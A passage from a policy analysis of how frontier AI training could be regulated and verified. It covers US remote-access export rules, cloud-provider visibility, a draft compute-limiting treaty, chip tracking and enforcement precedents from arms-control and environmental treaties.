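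*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and impose penalties. BIS could use this power where remote use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill covers software as well as hardware, and BIS would no longer have to tie every control to the movement of a chip.

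The bill remains a proposal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supports it, warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill would give BIS only the authority to make rules, so BIS would still have to write any requirement to identify customers or report their work.

Identity checks would catch companies that rent openly and would create records for investigators. They would be less effective against a customer who prepares, for example by setting up a front company with a clean owner and a real office, or by renting through a reseller. Officials who know about a suspicious customer may also choose not to act. Commerce added the Singaporean firm Megaspeed and six other entities in Southeast Asia to its trade blacklist in late November 2026. Megaspeed had been under investigation for supplying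 American computing power to Chinese customers, and Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce had paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS.

### What a cloud company can see

A company that hosts its own model sees the most of how people use it. It receives every request and produces every answer, so it can search for attempts to make a weapon, compare one user's requests over time and suspend an account. It may agree not to keep a customer's data, which makes patterns that develop slowly harder to find.

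A company that only rents out chips sees much less. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and the volume of data on its network. From these it can calculate the most computation a customer could have done, without reading the customer's code. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

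The way rented chips are used gives some indication of what they are being used for. Chips that train a large model usually run near full load for weeks and exchange a lot of data with one another. The load on chips that serve finished models rises and falls with customer demand over the day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model produces huge numbers of answers during training, much as it does when serving customers. A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total.

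The company couldn't tell from any of these measurements what a model is learning. A large run might be producing a weather model or a system that can design pathogens. Customers often control their own software and encrypt their files, and some recent chips can keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The American exemption for recommender systems has the same problem, because the same chips can rank products or train a language model. A data centre may have to rely on what its Chinese customer says, backed by a contract and checks on whether the pattern of use matches.

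The company could see more if the law required customers to open their systems, but this raises privacy concerns. Cloud companies hold medical records, unreleased products and journalists' notes. A duty to inspect customers' work would expose all of this to the company's staff, to any government that could demand it and to anyone who broke in. Foreign customers also worry that reports to Washington would reveal to a rival state which companies were building large models and when.

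This objection is strong against reading files and prompts but much weaker against counting chips. A cloud company can report a large training run without reading the customer's files, just as a bank can report a large transfer without reading the customer's letters. The objection's strength also depends on how many people the duty covers. The 2024 proposal would have required identification from every foreign customer, including a student who rented one small server for an afternoon. A duty that began at 700 H100s would exempt the student, but it would also miss people who misuse existing models, since they need far fewer chips.

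### Cutting off access

Supporters of cloud regulation say hosted models are easier to control than open-weight models because someone can cut off access. The American export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June support this claim for models already in use, because no government could have taken a model offline after thousands of people had downloaded it.

The argument is weaker for training. If a cloud company stops a run halfway, the customer loses time but may have saved copies of the unfinished model elsewhere. Acting after the run is too late, because the customer can quickly copy the finished model elsewhere. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times. At one byte per parameter, a model that size takes up 750 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in ten minutes. A rule for rented chips therefore has to work before or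 during training.

Cloud companies also have some control over who runs open models. Running that 750-billion-parameter model would take at least ten H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own ten, so many would rent them, and a cloud company could refuse a customer it knew to be a criminal. But renting ten chips is not unusual, and the number needed will fall as smaller models become more capable.

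All of this requires a state that is willing to give the order and able to enforce it. If Malaysia refused to act against a training run in Johor, the United States could not send its own officers to stop the machines. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips on governments that tolerate evasion, and it can blacklist the companies involved. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

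Early signs suggest that the pressure works on states and companies that want more American chips. According to November headlines in The Business Times, Malaysia was preparing to put data centres on alert over firms blacklisted by the United States, and Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though it may have fallen for other reasons.

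The threat to withhold chips affects only future supplies, and chips already in a data centre will keep working for years. It also has little force against a host that can get chips elsewhere. Rhodium Group estimates that with robust American enforcement, the gap in computing power in 2030 could be from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. A Chinese developer that trains in a Chinese data centre on Chinese chips has no foreign host or supplier that could cut it off. If its government wants the model, other states can act only against the company's business abroad or the government itself.

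## Whether breaches of an international agreement could be detected

Other states can act against a secret training run only if they learn about it, preferably before it ends. The most detailed plan for detecting such runs is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors who knew where all these chips were and what each was doing would know about every large training run.

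### The limits in the draft treaty

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its plans in advance and let officials see its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and have public weights, so states can't stop people from using them but could prevent large changes to them.

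The treaty would also limit chips, counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could visit. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second.

Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Even broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

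The treaty would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspected sites to find undeclared ones. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But each visit would need the unanimous approval of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own intelligence operations, but the other country would not learn what was in the building.

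The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state has no right to refuse an inspection. But Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has ever used the power to demand one.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a skilled developer would use 8-bit numbers and keep the chip at half its peak speed, which gives about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10^16 a second:

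10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the monitoring threshold in a week, but would need two years to break the ban. At a more ordinary speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, these times would be 18 days and five years. Larger clusters are much faster, so the plan gives priority to finding them:

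| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Under a timetable in an appendix, authorities would find clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run begun on the treaty's first day. The treaty itself gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, so its drafters evidently expect that finding the smallest ones will take longer than that.

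All these numbers depend on algorithms staying roughly as they were in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues is sixfold. At these rates, training would become between 4 and 11 times as efficient over the 16 months to December 2026. A run just within the limit today could therefore produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3. To allow for this, the treaty would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

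Lowering the chip limit to match would soon become impractical. At the threefold rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and at the sixfold rate after about 19 months. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

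### Checking chips at declared sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how one government could check another's claims about its chips. It assumes that the other government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The table lists the main methods and the paper's estimates of how long each would take to develop.

| Method | What it can reveal or prevent | Readiness | What the inspected state must allow |
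|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips against a register | missing chips | under a year | inspectors inside data centres |
| Joint control of everything entering and leaving | theft or diversion of chips | under two years | permanent monitoring on site |
| Satellite images | construction of large sites | under a year | nothing |
| Chips that report their location | chips that have moved | two to four years | suitable chips with well-protected keys |
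| Limits on data links between groups of chips | joint training by many groups | minor changes to existing technology | inspectors and cameras, but no access to code |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | false records of what chips did | needs a data centre both sides trust | access to code and models |
| Measuring power use and similar signals | large training runs | unreliable against a determined cheat | sensors, and perhaps brief access to code |
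| A secure processor sealed in with each chip | forbidden work on that chip | up to two years, then installation | temporary access to the chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | almost any breach | ready | protected contact with staff |

Inspectors could limit the data links between groups of, say, 128 chips. This would make a large training run too slow but leave a text chatbot working, because a chatbot, unlike a training run, mostly needs to send out short pieces of text. Services that produce images or video might work less well, and a change in training methods could make the limit useless.

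The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors rerun a sample of this declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. They then assess whether the unexplained time could have been used for a banned run. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips and the inspectors can account for 95% of their time in a 30-day month. The remaining 36,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^23 operations. That is well short of 10^24, but an operator who could secretly use the same share of time every month would reach that total in about eight months.

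The difficulty is finding somewhere to rerun the jobs. Code and trained models may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and neither side would want to send them to a building where the other might copy them.

Most methods for detecting breaches without letting foreign inspectors into a state's buildings are not ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch them off and let inspectors check that they stayed off. This would make cheating at a declared site hard, but it could shut down useful services.

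Progress since 2024 has been slow. When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty, they knew of no significant advance towards secure controls on chips, and still expected the best versions to take two to five years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software for recognising AI training could be deceived. It also warned that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

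Researchers have since begun to fill these gaps. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier against operators who try to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic as evidence of what its chips did, but doesn't address whether that work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) relies on measurements from only one type of Nvidia chip.

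A group of Chinese and Western researchers also concluded in November that such methods "vary in maturity" and need more testing. Shih, Song and colleagues add in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that officials and companies would have to help find arrangements acceptable to both countries. If the two governments signed a treaty in 2027, they would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and informants.

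### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Inspectors at declared sites can't see chips that a government has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known chips does, as dangerous models come to need less computation. States could still track each known chip, but secret sites could be smaller and therefore harder to find.

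Detection would start from poor records of where AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and a public catalogue of large sites covers only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might still be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret site with 10,000 chips, or 1% of a million missing ones, could complete a banned training run in 28 hours.

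Satellites can find large data centres fairly well. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above that level but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building, and a data centre with only 100 has no distinctive outward sign.

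Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that authorities could detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was hiding them. The researchers can't rule out that deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 would go undetected. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Higher limits on cluster size would be easier to verify. The plan by Miotti and colleagues would regulate clusters from about 100 H100s and ban them from about 10,000, while Aguirre's would regulate from about 1,000 and ban from about 100,000. Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing these bans than a limit of 16 H100s. But both plans allow training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit.

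Challenge inspections could help detect secret clusters, but only if inspectors knew where to look. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that could house a secret cluster. Twenty random visits a year would cover 1% of them. If intelligence narrowed the list to 40 equally likely buildings, 20 visits would have a 50% chance of finding the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that leads could also come from documents from companies that supply data centres and from checking building plans for hidden rooms, which nuclear inspectors already do. It warns that well-hidden sites, and training spread over many small ones, would be hard to detect through inspections.

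People may be a better source of leads than buildings. If, hypothetically, 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 87%. That chance falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%. The draft treaty would therefore ban retaliation and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. These protections would help least in the countries where secrecy is easiest to enforce, since people there may be unable to leave or to contact an inspector safely.

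### Research that needs only a few chips

The treaty's limits on research would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training AI outside monitored sites. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't improve AI's general capabilities.

These limits are harder to verify than limits on training. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 operations. Eight chips could perform that many operations in about 35 hours, and the treaty allows twice as many chips without monitoring. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

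The study does not show that a few chips are enough to reach the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more computation to find out which are worth using. If they tried a new method in a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice that it wasn't on the approved list. This is one of the more useful checks, but it would not detect work at a government's large secret site.

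Inspectors could also monitor the people who develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A broader estimate of the relevant people is in the tens of thousands. States could interview them and keep track of where they work. In a similar effort after the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped nuclear scientists find peaceful jobs so that they would be less tempted to work on other countries' weapons.

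Scher lists 28 measures for checking or supporting limits on research, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. The American financial regulator already gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he prefers code review by an AI, which could report a suspected breach without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI.

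Automation could make much of this obsolete. Once AI can do research without human experts, a secret project will need computing power but few people, so watching experts will reveal much less and there will be fewer people who might report the project. Scher notes that AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections. A treaty would therefore be much easier to verify if it took effect before AI could do this work.

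Even a ban that inspectors can't fully verify might slow research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. If it fell to 10% and algorithms improved proportionally more slowly, a threefold annual efficiency gain would shrink to about 12%. One chip would then take about 25 years, instead of two and a half, to be able to do the work of 16 chips today. Progress would be faster if the remaining 10% included most of the best researchers, or if AI was doing the research.

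### How much harder cheating has to become

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme could fail in several ways. Steady improvement in algorithms would make the limits too generous, and a sudden advance could do so with little warning. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. An entirely different kind of AI might need far fewer chips. A government could also run a secret project, or a country outside the treaty could build the system. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent this.

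Thierer objects that surveillance would miss some risky research. He is right about small experiments, and the drafters largely agree. Scher and Thiergart argue that a verification system doesn't have to catch everything. It should aim to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. They think weaker measures can still help, especially in combination.

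The treaty's limits could meet that target, but only if hidden clusters stayed small. A government that openly used 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. The same run would take 625 times as long on 16 hidden chips, 100 times as long on 100, and only ten times as long on 1,000. Inspectors would therefore have to find almost every cluster of 100 chips or more, and satellites would not help them find clusters as small as 100.

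The reply is stronger if a dangerous system needs much more computation than the treaty allows. A thousand hidden chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. If all detection methods together had a 40% chance of exposing the project in any given year, they would have about an 80% chance of exposing the three-year run, but less than a 2% chance of exposing the 12-day run before it ended. Detection therefore has to be more effective if a dangerous system requires less computation. The amount required is unknown, and it falls as algorithms improve.

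Detection also has to be good enough to reassure governments that comply with the treaty. If they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to comply only if the others do, a report that no large secret site has been found may not give them enough confidence to keep complying. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a rival is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

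## What can be done when a state breaks the rules

If inspectors found a forbidden training run, no international police force could enter the country and switch off the chips. Other governments would have to make the state stop, and most of their options take months or years to work. A large run takes only about 100 days, and 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 28 hours.

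### Enforcement without police

States have never given anyone a general power to enforce international law against them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved accept its authority, and it cannot enforce its own judgments. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

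The UN Security Council comes closest to having a police power. It can order all UN members to impose sanctions and can authorise them to use force. But this takes votes from nine of its fifteen members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers, could therefore each block action against themselves or an ally. The Council would be more useful if a company had moved its training run to a small country with no powerful ally.

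Governments can also act without the Council. If one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others may suspend their own obligations, so the offender loses the treaty's benefits. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in February 2023, the United States stopped sending it some data on American missiles. The parties to an AI treaty could cut an offender off from shared AI services, safety research or new chips. If they also dropped their own limits on training, they would punish the offender, but more countries would then be racing to build artificial general intelligence.

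Trade measures could include tariffs and a ban on selling chips, spare parts and chip-making machines. An ordinary dispute at the World Trade Organization should take about a year under its rules, and its appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Governments that wanted to act at once would probably claim a national security exception. Sanctions go further by freezing the developer's money and barring banks from dealing with it, but none of these measures would stop chips that were already running.

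Sabotage or force could stop a state that breaks the rules. But the UN Charter bans force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack, so a government that bombed a data centre would need a very broad definition of self-defence to justify it. The law on sabotage by software is less clear, and governments that do it usually don't admit it.

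Governments can often begin to respond within days, but it can take far longer for the response to have the result they want:

| Response | Case | Time to begin | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of treaty rights | Syria, after a sarin attack in April 2017 | 4 years | Syria lost its vote in the treaty body |
| Security Council sanctions | Iraq, after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 | 4 days | Iraq was still in Kuwait when a coalition began bombing, over five months later |
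| Security Council sanctions | North Korea, after its first nuclear test in October 2006 | 5 days | five more tests by 2017 |
| Sanctions without the Council | Russia, after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 | days | Russia was still fighting more than three years later |
| Missile strike | Syria, after the same sarin attack | 3 days | another chemical attack a year later |

If an informant revealed a 100-day training run on its 30th day, sanctions could be in place within a week, leaving nine weeks for them to work. The near-total embargo on Iraq had not worked after 23 weeks. The developer would already have its chips and electricity, so sanctions would stop the run only if the government gave in to avoid the harm they would do later. A 28-hour run would be over before governments had called a meeting about it.

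Punishing a state after a banned training run is less useful than stopping the run, because other states can't easily take away what it has gained. Inspectors can watch a government burn its nerve gas, but they can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Penalties would therefore serve mainly as a deterrent.

Penalties work better if governments know them beforehand. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They would still have to judge the evidence. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963, the Soviets offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty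 the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

A faster method may be for the parties to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, as in some proposals described in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Any party could then halt development almost immediately, without a vote, by withholding its key. But the necessary hardware isn't ready, the keys would not affect hidden chips, and each government would have to let a rival turn off its computers. Finke assumes that no such system exists and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

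### Four treaties and the states that broke them

| Treaty | In force since | Breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | North Korea hid plutonium production | it left in 2003 and tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | most of its stockpile was gone by 2014, but attacks continued |
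| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme | Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1989 | factories in China made a banned gas from about 2012 | emissions fell after scientists exposed them in 2018 |

The nuclear treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the treaty. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. The treaty isn't the only cause of this restraint, since American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons.

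North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1992 inspectors noticed that its account of its plutonium did not add up. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which were never finished. The deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty, arguing that it had only one day of its old notice left to serve. Finke notes that many parties still don't recognise the withdrawal. In the 14 years between the inspectors' discovery and North Korea's first nuclear test, other governments tried inducements, threats and isolation. They did not use force, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

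Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty under threat. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States prepared to bomb the country, and Russia helped negotiate a deal to prevent it. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of these left the country in June 2014. This quick removal happened because the United States and Russia both wanted it. By 2017 they disagreed. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack that year, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The treaty's wider record is good. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, with inspectors checking the work.

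The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing in 1972, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

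The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. It has phased out 98% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Its members restricted trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid poor ones to switch to alternatives. When Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline, donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. The worst known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions had been rising for about six years, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and global emissions soon fell.

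### Whether a limit on AI has the same advantages

Compliance was easiest for states that had a good substitute for what they gave up. Chemical companies could sell new refrigerants, and an army with modern missiles has little need for nerve gas. North Korea's leaders saw no substitute for a bomb that would deter an invasion. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would probably see no substitute for it either. A limit on training would still leave today's models available, so most businesses would lose much less than military planners would.

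Inspections clearly helped. Nuclear inspectors caught North Korea early, while the Soviet biological programme grew for years under a treaty without inspections. But the North Korean case shows that detection is not enough to stop a determined offender that is too dangerous to attack. Any state with both a frontier AI project and nuclear weapons would be even harder to stop.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had time to respond to violations. Six years of illegal CFC-11 production set back the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, so the parties could find the breach late and still correct it. They also had time to negotiate with Russia instead of punishing it. An uncontrollable AI, by contrast, might do irreversible harm within weeks of its training.

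Political support inside countries matters too. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* uses a framework by Hoffman and Røttingen, who identified three features that make health treaties effective. These are incentives that match members' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups that push for implementation. Most of the officials and experts interviewed said the voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad had caused no significant policy change in four rich countries after four years. The Montreal Protocol had all three features, including chemical companies that stood to profit from substitutes. A strict limit on AI would cost the richest companies in the field a lot of money, although some of them have asked for limits of their own.

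### A review of 224 studies

Four famous treaties could easily mislead, but Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. They could combine the results of 82 of these. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

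The researchers found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, which consistently worked. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security), they found no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

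Outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This weakens the case for an AI body that would receive reports and publish assessments but could not impose penalties. Treaties negotiated among a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated among many, which favours starting with a small coalition.

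The researchers had planned the comparisons by policy area and enforcement in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But the review has serious limits as a guide to AI. It included only treaties among more than two countries, so it provides no evidence about START, New START or a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and nobody has measured the effects of most of them, but *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

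Failing to find an effect also does not prove that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties may lack good studies. A treaty that nearly every country has joined leaves few outsiders for comparison, and nobody can observe how many nuclear powers there would be without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Selection could also partly explain the result on enforcement. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties might do better even if nobody ever imposed one. To combine different kinds of outcomes, the researchers converted them into a common statistic that reflects how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how much good a treaty did.

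Tying an AI agreement to access to chips and markets might give it the advantages of a trade treaty. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts this would work on China, which it accuses of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement. That is a hawkish reading, but any country with a large enough market can make its partners hesitate to punish it.

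### Leaving a treaty lawfully

A state can also avoid penalties by withdrawing. Most arms treaties allow a party to leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party decides for itself whether they have. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty banned. Russia objected but had no legal way to stop the withdrawal.

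Finke surveyed the exit terms of several treaties and considers START perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991. It set detailed, verifiable limits for 15 years and required six months' notice of withdrawal. New START followed in 2010, with a term of ten years and three months' notice. The two governments extended it by five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of not complying, and the treaty expired in February 2026. These treaties restrained both countries for long periods, but their survival depended on both governments being willing to renew them.

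Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, because a state outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

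A member that gave notice on January 1 could spend four months gathering chips without breaking any limit, start a 100-day run on May 1, and finish in early August. Its rivals would have about seven months to persuade it to stay, which is far better than discovering a secret run halfway through. But they would also use those months to prepare their own runs, so one withdrawal would probably end the treaty for everyone. A longer notice period would help only if the departing state respected it. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Naval Treaty required, and it began building battleships far above the limit soon after it was free to.

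None of the treaties Finke examined defines when its purpose has been met. This could be a weakness in an AI treaty, because a government may hesitate to accept a cap if it can't see how the cap would be raised. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what developers must show before the cap is relaxed. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

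### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely less on treaties and more on the threat of sabotage, which needs no vote. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it finished. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each state would therefore hold back from seeking sole control, and might accept inspections to show that it was doing so.

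Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy targets because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories have lax security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But North Korea still got its bomb, and after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme whose full extent inspectors learned only after the 1991 war.

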